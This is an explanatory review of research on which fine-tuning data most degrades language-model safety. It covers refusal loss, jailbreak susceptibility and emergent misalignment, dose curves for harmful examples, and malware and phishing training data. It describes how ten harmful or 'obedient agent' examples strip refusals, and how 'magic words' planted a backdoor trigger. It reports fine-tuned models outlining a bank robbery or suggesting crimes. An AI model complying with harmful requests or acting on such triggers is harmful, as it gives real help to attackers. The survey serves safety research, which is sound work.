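# Which categories of fine-tuning data most degrade language-model safety

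## What does it mean for training data to make a model less safe?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Businesses and researchers use it to fit a general chat model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or marking homework. It can also make the model less safe. A fine-tuned model may carry out requests that the original refused, or give malicious answers on subjects that its new training data did not cover.

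How much fine-tuning reduces a model's safety depends heavily on the data. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that training on ten openly harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B's refusals remained intact after training on 1,600 school maths problems. Ranking kinds of data by the harm they do requires a definition of "less safe", a phrase researchers use for at least three different things.

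### How a chat model learns to refuse, and how it can unlearn it

Developers build a chat model in two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document convincingly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse them. Post-training teaches it to do both. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples where the preferred answer is a polite refusal.

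Companies train their models differently. According to Cao and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while Google trained Gemma 3 to imitate another model's outputs and then used reinforcement learning. In every case, the model learns refusal late in training and stores it in the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) as its other abilities, so later training can overwrite it.

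Supervised fine-tuning, the kind that matters most here, works on examples with three parts: a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Write θ for the model's current weights. Training looks for a change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target answer, so the sum shrinks as the target answers become more likely. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates which way to nudge each weight, then nudges it. The formula has no term for safety, so if a nudge that helps with cooking questions also weakens refusal, nothing in the procedure corrects this.

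Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on instead. It replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin tables whose product is the same size as W. The shorter dimension of B and A is called the "rank". A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 add-on for it holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. LoRA therefore needs far fewer computing resources, and most of the experiments on this subject use it.

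The LoRA add-on limits how the model can change, but those changes can still make it less safe. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three general-purpose datasets, the LoRA versions complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests and the fully fine-tuned versions with 54% to 84%. The two methods also used different learning rates (how much each training step changes the model), so the gap is not purely an effect of LoRA. The gap is still a good reason not to compare a LoRA result from one paper with a full fine-tuning result from another.

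### Three outcomes that share a name

Refusal loss means that a fine-tuned model is more likely to carry out harmful requests it used to decline. Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for instructions on robbing a bank, before and after fine-tuning it separately on two datasets, neither of which teaches that robbing banks is acceptable. The original model refused. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, it started a numbered plan that began with researching the bank's security. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, the set of maths problems, it still refused.

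A model can become less resistant to adversarial prompts while still refusing plain harmful requests about as often as before. An adversarial prompt may wrap the request in a role-play, or add a string of odd characters that a program has found to make the refusal fail. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 476 questions and answers about cybersecurity. The success rate of 400 plain harmful requests barely changed, from 17.0% to 17.75%, while that of 80 requests reworked by an automated attack rose from 13.8% to 18.8%. Only the changes can be compared, because the two sets contain different requests. The second rise is thin evidence, since it amounts to four requests.

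An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows the split much more clearly. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, and 100 examples of ordinary refusals. The resulting model gave the worst grade of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, not far from the original model's 1.8%. When the magic words were added, it did so 63.3% of the time. The researchers planted this weakness, whereas an attacker would normally have to find one, but the model would have come close to passing a safety test made only of plain requests.

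The third outcome is emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on subjects unrelated to the narrow data a model was fine-tuned on. Researchers first reported it in a model trained to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they told it they needed money quickly and wanted ten ideas, its first suggestion was to rob a bank, followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. In the Llama example, the model went along with a robbery the user had brought up, but here it suggested one in response to an innocent question.

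A dataset can cause one of these without the others because they depend on different changes in the model. A shift in how the model begins its answers may be enough to cause refusal loss. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier was as accurate as before in all of them, including versions that complied with most harmful requests. But just before the first word of the answer, the internal states for harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side. This suggests that fine-tuning did not simply erase the information about which requests are harmful, though the experiment does not establish that the models still use that information or that the shift causes the compliance.

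Emergent misalignment does not require a loss of refusals, because it can occur in a model that hardly refused anything to begin with. Wang and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, whose developers had filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. This model scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow areas, such as its replies to vulnerable users. It was not otherwise generally malicious, so a lack of refusals is not the same as emergent misalignment. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary version did, so the ordinary version's refusals gave it no noticeable protection.

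Misaligned behaviour and refusal loss can even move in opposite directions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen narrow datasets. Gemma-3-12B's misaligned behaviour rose on average by 22% of the distance to the worst possible score, while its refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. That refusal rate is a rough guide to refusal loss because it covers many questions that don't ask for anything dangerous. Still, a developer who watched only the refusal rate would have concluded that Gemma had become slightly more cautious.

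### Putting a number on it

Safety degradation is the change for the worse in a safety measure between the model before fine-tuning and the model after it. If a higher score means more harm, then

degradation = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

In the Llama example, Cao and colleagues sent each model 288 harmful requests. The original complied with 2 of them (0.7%) and one version trained on Alpaca complied with 170 (59.0%), a degradation of 58.3 percentage points. The version trained on maths problems complied with 1 (0.3%), a degradation of −0.4 points. That difference is a single request, which is too small to show that the maths data made the model safer.

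Subtracting the compliance rate before fine-tuning matters because models start at different rates. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the requests before fine-tuning and 28.1% after one harmless run, an increase of 3.8 points. Qwen3-8B went from 3.1% to 23.3% after a different harmless run, an increase of 20.2 points. Qwen degraded more, even though its final compliance rate was lower.

Papers use different signs and scales to report changes in safety. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the change in robustness, so a negative number means the model got worse. Domingues and colleagues divide the rise in misalignment by the largest rise possible, so a model going from 50% to 75% misaligned scores 0.5 rather than 0.25.

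The scores depend on a test set and a judge. The test set is a fixed list of prompts that both versions of the model answer. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They also kept the system prompt the same before and after training. This was necessary because GPT-3.5 Turbo's score before fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the system prompt.

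Most researchers then use judge models, language models that score other models' answers, to decide which answers are harmful. Cao and colleagues did so because they had about 42,000 answers to label, far too many to read. The judge receives the request, the answer and a written rubric. In the rubric of Qi and colleagues, a 1 means that the model declined and a 5 that it did what the user wanted without reservation. They report the average score and the "harmfulness rate", the share of answers that score 5. Cao and colleagues instead use four labels (refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherent) and count even a partial attempt with a disclaimer as compliance. A 30% rate of harmful answers in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 30% in the other.

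The measured loss of safety depends heavily on the scoring method. Qi and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo in several ways before and after a single pass of training on Alpaca. Its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% according to the GPT-4 judge. A cruder method, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains stock phrases of refusal, showed a rise from 11.2% to 44.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing before training and 1.8% after. It is built to catch toxic or explicit language, so politely worded malware gets past it. The phrase-matching method also made mistakes, counting an answer with real advice on smuggling as harmless because it included the word "illegal".

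Judge models do better than that, but they are not fully reliable. The two judges that Cao and colleagues used came from different companies and agreed on 98.7% of the answers from LoRA-trained models. This suggests that the judgments are consistent, but both judges could still make the same mistake, and no human labelled the answers in that study.

Emergent misalignment needs a different test, because a list of harmful requests would mostly miss it. A model that explains how to rob a bank when asked does not necessarily recommend robbing one. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, many of them innocent, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and their judge checked the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal and unethical acts.

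### What counts as a category

A data category is a group of training examples that share a label. The label can refer to at least four things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them.

Training data can differ in topic, such as medicine, law, cars or malware, and in how harmful its answers are. Wang and colleagues separated the two by generating 6,000 questions in each of several fields and writing correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Models trained on the wrong answers became misaligned and models trained on the correct ones did not, even though the topics were the same.

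A category can also describe apparent intent, meaning the kind of assistant the examples seem to portray. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the assistant introduces itself as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the team's own GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. Yet after training on these ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled most harmful requests. Anyone labelling the dataset by topic or by the harmfulness of its answers would have called it safe.

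The last factor is the format of the exchange. Cao and colleagues divide their five harmless datasets into instruction-style ones, with varied requests and free-form answers, and task-style ones, where the model repeatedly solves the same kind of problem. Code-Alpaca, a set of programming exercises, is in the instruction-style group with the general-purpose Alpaca, and it did a similar kind of damage.

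In the datasets that people download, all four tend to differ at once, along with the number of examples. Pandey and colleagues compared six datasets that they named mostly by subject. The legal one had 500 examples, with answers averaging about 45 tokens, while one of the two harmful ones had 4,994, with answers averaging 374. They stopped each training run at the same level of error, which helps, but a difference in results between "legal" and "harmful" could still come from answer length or dataset size. Researchers can avoid this problem with a matched control, a comparison dataset with the same prompts and size in which only the property under study is changed. Domingues and colleagues had controls with the same prompts for twelve of their thirteen datasets.

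### Where a model fails does not reveal what it was trained on

In this literature, "malware" can mean either a category of training examples about malicious software or a category of test prompts that request it. A result such as "safety fell most on malware" nearly always refers to the test prompts, but it is easy to misread as a finding about the training data.

Qi and colleagues found that malware was among the test categories where safety weakened most consistently after training on harmless data like Alpaca. They suspected that the original safety training or the pre-training text had covered the categories unevenly, which would mean the weakness existed before fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, reports that models trained on ten harmful examples became receptive to requests for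 malware and bomb-making instructions, and adds that "we never trained the model on these specific tasks."

Pandey and colleagues' cybersecurity experiment has the same pattern on a small scale. Of the four extra requests that succeeded under the automated attack, one was about cybercrime, two were about copyright, and one was about manipulation.

An experiment on model weights gives some evidence of why failures spread like this. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers about malware, excluded any that also matter for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero. The models then also produced much less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. If different kinds of harmful answers depend on the same weights, training that changes those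 weights could affect results in almost any test category. This last step is an inference, because the experiment removed weights from existing models and did not compare training datasets.

The two kinds of category sometimes overlap, and the overlap must then be removed. When a model was trained on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues leave malware requests out of the test, because bad code from such a model only reflects its training. They count a behaviour as emergent only when it appears outside the area the model was trained on.

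## How much worse are openly harmful examples than harmless ones?

Most comparisons of harmful and harmless training data go back to a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, which used three tiers of data. The first tier was openly harmful and paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The researchers took these examples from an Anthropic dataset in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and checked by hand that each one was harmful. The second tier was the ten "Absolutely Obedient Agent" examples. The third was ordinary instruction data: Alpaca, the similar Dolly dataset, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images.

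The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat with full fine-tuning. The table shows the harmfulness rate (the share of the 330 harmful requests whose answers got the worst grade) before and after training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training data | Examples | Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
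| Openly harmful | 10 | 5 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Openly harmful | 50 | 5 | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 5 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Obedient identity | 10 | 3 | 0% → 7.3% | 0% → 54.2% |
| Obedient identity | 10 | 5 | 0% → 49.1% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Obedient identity | 10 | 10 | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | full dataset | 1 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
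| Dolly | full dataset | 1 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | full dataset | 1 | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Openly harmful data raised the rate of harmful responses by 50 to 90 percentage points, and harmless data raised it by 12 to 26. Ten harmful examples did more than three times as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as Alpaca, which has about 50,000 examples. Training on those ten cost less than $0.20, and the equivalent run on Llama-2 updated the weights only five times. The obedient-identity examples could do about as much damage as the harmful ones, but GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more passes through them.

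Harmful content explains only part of the gap, because the tiers also differed in how the models were trained. For Llama-2, the harmful runs used a learning rate two and a half times as high as the harmless runs, and batches of 10 examples instead of 128. Training Llama-2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally reduced safety further. The system prompts differed too. The one for the harmful tier told the model to always execute users' instructions, and the one for the identity tier told it to be absolutely obedient. These prompts had little effect on the original models, whose harmfulness rates stayed below 2%, but may have had more after training.

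Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, compared two openly harmful datasets more closely. They mixed 100 examples from each with 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture with the same settings. The original model gave harmful answers to 4% of their test requests. That figure rose to 98% with examples from LAT-Harmful, but only to 16% with examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They note that LAT-Harmful consists of direct questions with particularly harmful answers. Qi and colleagues got far more damaging results with Anthropic red-teaming data, but they selected their examples by hand and did not mix them with harmless ones.

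An 82-point difference between two openly harmful datasets is larger than most of the differences between tiers in the 2023 experiment, and it can change the order of the tiers. In the same study, 100 obedient-identity examples produced an average harmful-answer rate of 75% over five runs, far above the 16% from the red-teaming data. That comparison is less fair because the identity runs lasted five epochs instead of three and used three times the learning rate.

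Adding safety examples, in which the assistant refuses harmful requests, can nearly close the gap between openly harmful and harmless data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 to Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, lowered the rate from 31.8% to 22.1%. Harmless data can also weaken safety considerably on its own. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, 84 of 138 harmless fine-tuning runs raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points.

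### Which test categories weakened most

In Qi and colleagues' experiment, harmless fine-tuning weakened safety most consistently in the test categories of malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. The pattern appeared in all five harmless runs, two on GPT-3.5 Turbo and three on Llama-2, so it was probably not just noise.

Training a model on Alpaca and testing it on 11 kinds of request shows the effects of Alpaca, but not what training on malware text would do. To learn that, a researcher has to train a model on malware text, test it on the same requests, and compare the results.

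Later studies found somewhat different weaknesses. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) used a filter to select the 1,000 training examples most likely to damage safety. Training on them markedly increased harmful answers about adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, with no significant change for physical harm or illegal activities. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found that three models that use only part of their network for each token were weakest on fraud and privacy after fine-tuning. Fraud or phishing appears on all three lists, while malware appears only on the first. The studies used different models, training data and tests, any of which could explain the different results.

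### What happens as the amount of harmful data rises

Purely harmful datasets reach their full effect with few examples. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 harmful examples. The model broke the safety rules on 0% of test questions before training, and on 93.0%, 99.5%, 100% and 100% after training, respectively.

Customers' datasets are more likely to be harmless with some harmful examples mixed in, so several later studies varied the harmful share. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave a Llama-2-7B model their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems, replacing up to 30% of them with harmful requests and answers. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, did something similar with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 examples, and also varied how much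 safety training the model received beforehand. Hu and colleagues mixed LAT-Harmful with dialogue summaries, also using 1,000 examples in total.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for each share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The studies used different tests and judges, so comparisons are most reliable within a row.

| Experiment | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
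|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 | – | – | – |
| Ham and colleagues, 10,000 safety examples beforehand | 2.2 | 16.2 | – | 57.3 | 71.3 | – | – |
| Ham and colleagues, 1,000 safety examples beforehand | 4.9 | 48.1 | – | 78.2 | 79.8 | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 95 | – | 98 | 98 | 99 | 97 |

The curves level off, but at very different doses. Hu and colleagues' curve is already flat at 10% harmful data. In Ham and colleagues' experiment, the model with little safety training gained only 1.6 points between 30% and 50% harmful data, while the model with more safety training gained 14. The amount of earlier safety training therefore affects where the curve flattens. The type of harmful data probably does too, since LAT-Harmful was much more damaging than the red-teaming data.

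The apparent effect of harmful examples also depends on the harmless data they are mixed with. Alssum and colleagues repeated their 10% experiment with two other tasks. When the task was classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, replacing a tenth of the data with harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 78.3%. With programming exercises, the rate rose from 46.4% to 86.9%. These are increases of 72.1 and 40.5 points, compared with only 10.7 for maths. The harmful examples came from the same source each time, and the three models' final rates were within about ten points of each other. The increases differed mostly because the task data had already done different amounts of damage.

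This makes categories of harmful data harder to rank, because on the flat part of the curve two categories can look equally damaging even if one needs ten times as many examples to do the same damage. A high dose also shrank the measured difference between Ham and colleagues' two models. At a harmful share of 10%, they differed by 31.9 points, which made the benefit of the extra safety training obvious. At 50%, they differed by 8.5 points.

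Measuring a category's effect by removing it from a large harmful dataset has the same problem. This leave-one-out effect is the safety degradation with all categories minus the degradation with one removed. When Hu and colleagues' harmful share was 10% instead of 90%, the dataset had 100 harmful examples instead of 900, yet the rate of harmful answers was only two points lower. If the other 800 examples had been a category, its leave-one-out effect would have looked negligible. Hu and colleagues likewise expect removing a single harmful example to improve safety only if the model isn't already saturated with harmful data.

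Low doses avoid this, but the useful range can be narrow. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to disturb the internal signals that Llama-3.1-8B's refusals depend on. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six models on between 5 and 100 harmful examples and found that the dose needed to break refusal varied by model. At 100 examples, all six refused at most 6% of harmful requests, down from more than 90%. As a defence, they also tried freezing the first 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers during training. The model then still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of its training data was harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% was.

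Counting only refusals can miss a protection's effect on safety. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model OLMo-2-13B refused almost nothing, with or without the protection of frozen layers. But Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, rated 89% to 95% of OLMo's answers unsafe without frozen layers and 23% to 63% with them. Across the six protected models, most answers that were rated safe but weren't refusals contained a legal or ethical warning.

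### Does training on one kind of harm weaken refusal of other kinds?

The most direct evidence that training on some categories of harmful examples can weaken refusals in others comes from Yang and colleagues. They collected questions in 13 categories based on uses that OpenAI prohibits, and left everything labelled as illegal activity, hate speech or malware out of the training data. They then trained eight models from five organisations on 100 examples from the other categories and tested them on 200 questions from the three excluded ones. The models broke the safety rules on 98% to 99.5% of these questions, compared with 0% to 25.5% before training.

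The category labels were imperfect, however. One "physical harm" question is about how to hack into a city's water supply system, which is close to the malware category that the researchers held out. Some of the other prohibited categories contain questions that are barely harmful, such as how to legally evict a tenant.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of categories while keeping the total at 100 examples. An automatic harmfulness score rose from 0.0138 with two categories to 0.0153 with ten, so the score with two was already about 90% of the score with ten. The comparison doesn't show whether some pairs of categories would have done more damage than others.

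No published study appears to have trained separate copies of a model on malware, fraud, hate speech and other categories, with the same number of examples in each, and then tested every copy on every category. The studies of dose cannot fill this gap because their harmful data mixes categories. Alssum and colleagues took theirs from BeaverTails and Lee and colleagues from PKU-SafeRLHF, which cover 14 and 19 categories of harm respectively, according to *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026).

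Research on models' internal workings gives indirect reasons to expect broad transfer. The spread that Orgad and colleagues saw after removing malware weights also appeared for almost every other pair of categories, even though they excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. The malware weights overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions. However, these weights help produce harmful answers, and losing the tendency to refuse is a different change, since the models could still refuse without these weights.

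*C-ΔΘ* (2026) is closer to the question because it deals with refusal itself, though it adds refusals rather than removing them. It describes edits to a model's weights that make the model refuse one category of request. The edited models also refused more requests in neighbouring categories, especially the versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The loss of refusals might spread in the same way, but it may not mirror how new refusals spread.

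A model's internal signal for harm differs partly by category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) studied the part specific to each of 11 kinds of harm. Adding some of these category-specific signals while the model processed a harmless instruction made the instruction seem harmful, while others had little effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. But a signal that makes a request seem harmful doesn't necessarily trigger a refusal. In Qwen, the hate and harassment signal raised judgements of harm by 60.6 points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time, while the illegal activity signal raised them by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Refusal may therefore be tied more closely to some categories than to others, so training on different harms could have different effects.

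## What happens when a model is trained on malware and social-engineering material?

A company that builds tools for security analysts needs to train its model on descriptions of how malware works and how phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or money. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than machines. Much of this material reads like an answer to a harmful request, so training on it might make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

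In two studies, three researchers at the University of Kent fine-tuned language models on a large dataset that covers eight kinds of attack. The models became much less safe. But each model was trained on all eight kinds at once, so neither study can show whether malware or phishing did more damage.

### A dataset of attack descriptions without working code

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) presents 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about cyber security. The data comes from academic papers, industry reports, databases of known software flaws, and capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles. The paper calls the data "pseudo-malicious" because it describes malicious actions in steps or pseudo-code (an outline of a program that a computer can't run) but contains no working harmful code.

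The same researchers break the dataset down by type of attack in a follow-up paper, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). The numbers of pairs below are calculated from their percentages.

| Data category | Share | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 35% | 19,200 |
| Social engineering and phishing | 25% | 13,700 |
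| Denial of service (overwhelming a system with traffic) | 10% | 5,500 |
| Man-in-the-middle (secretly intercepting communications) | 10% | 5,500 |
| Zero-day exploits (using flaws that have no fix yet) | 8% | 4,400 |
| Password attacks | 6% | 3,300 |
| Attacks on internet-connected devices | 3% | 1,600 |
| Injection (slipping commands into a program's input) | 3% | 1,600 |

These categories overlap. A phishing email often delivers malware, and malware may exploit a zero-day flaw, so one example could reasonably carry two or three labels. The categories also differ greatly in size, which ElZemity and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

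The dataset includes both malware analysis, which is defensive work, and descriptions of how to create malware. Its eight labels describe only the topic, so they don't separate the two, though a model might learn quite different things from each.

### What the training did to safety scores

In the first study, ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models, ranging from Phi 3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to Llama 2 70B, for ten epochs. They used DeepEval, an automated tool, to test the models against ten security risks listed by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. All seven models became less safe against every type of attack. On prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input that manipulates the model's behaviour, Llama 3.1 8B's security score fell from 0.95 to 0.15 (higher is safer). The models also learned about cyber security, and the best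 scored 92.5% on CyberMetric, a test of that knowledge.

These models may have trained for three epochs instead of ten. An early version of ElZemity and colleagues' follow-up paper gives three, though it describes the same seven models and the same fall from 0.95 to 0.15. It also describes the tests in more detail. DeepEval combined 25 kinds of weakness with 11 attack techniques, such as disguising a request or spreading it over several messages, to make 275 attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers ran each test five times and averaged the scores, which reduces chance variation from a model's answers but not from its training.

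The final version of the follow-up covers Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 8B. The researchers trained them for three epochs and tested them with garak, an Nvidia tool that sends a model thousands of test prompts and counts its failures. The table shows Mistral's failure rates in six of the seven risk categories tested. The last column shows the rates for a separate copy of Mistral trained on the same material with safety warnings added.

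| Test category | Test cases | Before training | After the original data | After the reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
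| Misinformation | 3,910 | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. In the remaining category, sensitive information disclosure, the four models had failure rates of 55.6% to 63.0% after training on the original data.

Some of the category names are misleading. "Data and model poisoning" usually means tampering with a model's training, but these tests mostly prompt the model to write toxic text or malware. The misinformation tests check whether the model goes along with false statements and whether it recommends software packages that don't exist. The embedding tests include questions about prime numbers. A model could fail many of these tests because it had become less accurate, without becoming more willing to help with something harmful, so the garak results mix refusal loss with other kinds of deterioration.

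In their text, ElZemity and colleagues call prompt injection the most severely affected category, with a failure rate of up to 77.5% for DeepSeek R1. But their table lists 72.0% for prompt injection and 77.5% for misinformation, so the figure in the text probably belongs to misinformation. Which category is worst also depends on the measure. After training, Mistral's failure rate was highest for misinformation, but it increased most for prompt injection, by 59.6 points. The increases for poisoning and misinformation were nearly as large, at 59.4 and 58.6 points.

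### Why these results cannot rank malware against phishing

Even a corrected list of the worst test categories would not show which training examples caused the failures. The malware examples or the phishing examples could have caused nearly all of them, or either group alone might have been enough.

The last possibility is serious because the dataset is so large. ElZemity and colleagues used batches of 16 examples, so each epoch updated the weights about 3,400 times. Qi and colleagues needed only five updates on openly harmful examples to undo much of Llama-2's safety training. Each pseudo-malicious example may well do less damage than an openly harmful one. But removing every malware example from CyberLLMInstruct would still leave about 35,700 others, and the failure rates might hardly change even if malware were the most damaging category.

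Training on everyday instructions alone can do considerable damage. Neither study included a harmless dataset of the same size for comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from the attack descriptions.

ElZemity and colleagues list an ablation of the different data categories as future work, along with a study of datasets of different sizes and content. No published follow-up appears to have run the ablation. It would need equal amounts of data from each category, small enough for differences between the categories' effects to show.

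### The same attacks with warnings added

The rewording experiment is the closest thing to a control. ElZemity and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite every pair in the dataset, keeping the technical content but adding warnings about misuse, the legal limits and explanations of how defenders could use the information. Many commercial models had refused the task on safety grounds. DeepSeek-R1 is open, so the researchers could run it on their own computers.

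Mistral's failure rate on prompt injection was 68.7% after training on the original pairs and only 6.3% after training on the reworded ones. DeepSeek R1 8B's rate with the reworded pairs was even lower, at 4.2%. Misinformation was an exception, because all four models failed more often after training on the reworded pairs than before. Failure rates rose from 16.0% to 20.8% for Mistral, from 14.9% to 19.7% for Llama 3, from 17.2% to 22.4% for Gemma 2 and from 17.6% to 19.0% for DeepSeek R1. The original pairs caused much larger increases.

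The results suggest that topic alone does not cause the damage, since the reworded dataset covered the same attacks. They also make it less likely that thousands of training steps on any technical text would have caused the damage.

It's much harder to say what did cause the damage, because the rewriting changed several things at once. It added safety text and probably changed the style and length of the answers. It also replaced text from many sources with text generated by a single language model.

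The added safety text may have protected the models directly, as refusals did when Qi and colleagues mixed them into harmful data. Mistral's results support this, since its failure rate fell below its starting point in five of the six categories in the table. If the rewriting had only removed harmful wording, the models should have ended up about as safe as they started. The reworded attack descriptions might still have done damage that the warnings more than offset. Using the same model to rewrite the dataset without adding warnings would have helped to separate these explanations.

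Warnings can also lead a phrase-matching test to pass harmful answers. The tests' running times are weak evidence against this explanation. Mistral took 69 minutes to complete the garak tests before training, 112 minutes after training on the original data and 65 minutes after training on the reworded data. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the longer time to detailed answers in place of quick refusals. By that reasoning, a model that added warnings to detailed answers should also have been slow. The 65 minutes fit better with short answers, perhaps many of them refusals, though running time is a crude measure. If so, the models trained on the reworded data really were safer, but they may also have been less useful to a security analyst than the researchers suggest.

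### Defensive cyber security data did little damage

Pandey and colleagues got a very different result from data also labeled "cyber security". Their dataset is small and appears to focus on defense. In the sample they print, the question describes a piece of Android malware and the answer recommends anti-malware software.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on this dataset and on each of five others. They attacked each resulting model with three automated methods that search for wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They used each method on 80 harmful requests, for a total of 240 attacks per model. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

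| Training data | Examples in the dataset | Successful attacks out of 240 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 45 | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 48 | 20.0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 52,002 | 49 | 20.4% |
| Cyber security | 476 | 52 | 21.7% |
| Legal | 500 | 52 | 21.7% |
| LAT-Harmful | 4,948 | 102 | 42.5% |
| CB-Harmful | 4,994 | 148 | 61.7% |

The models trained on the cyber security and legal datasets each allowed seven more successful attacks than the original model. The cyber security model allowed only three more than the model trained on general instructions. Both harmful datasets did far more damage. They include requests for help with fraud and other crimes, and CB-Harmful also covers cybercrime.

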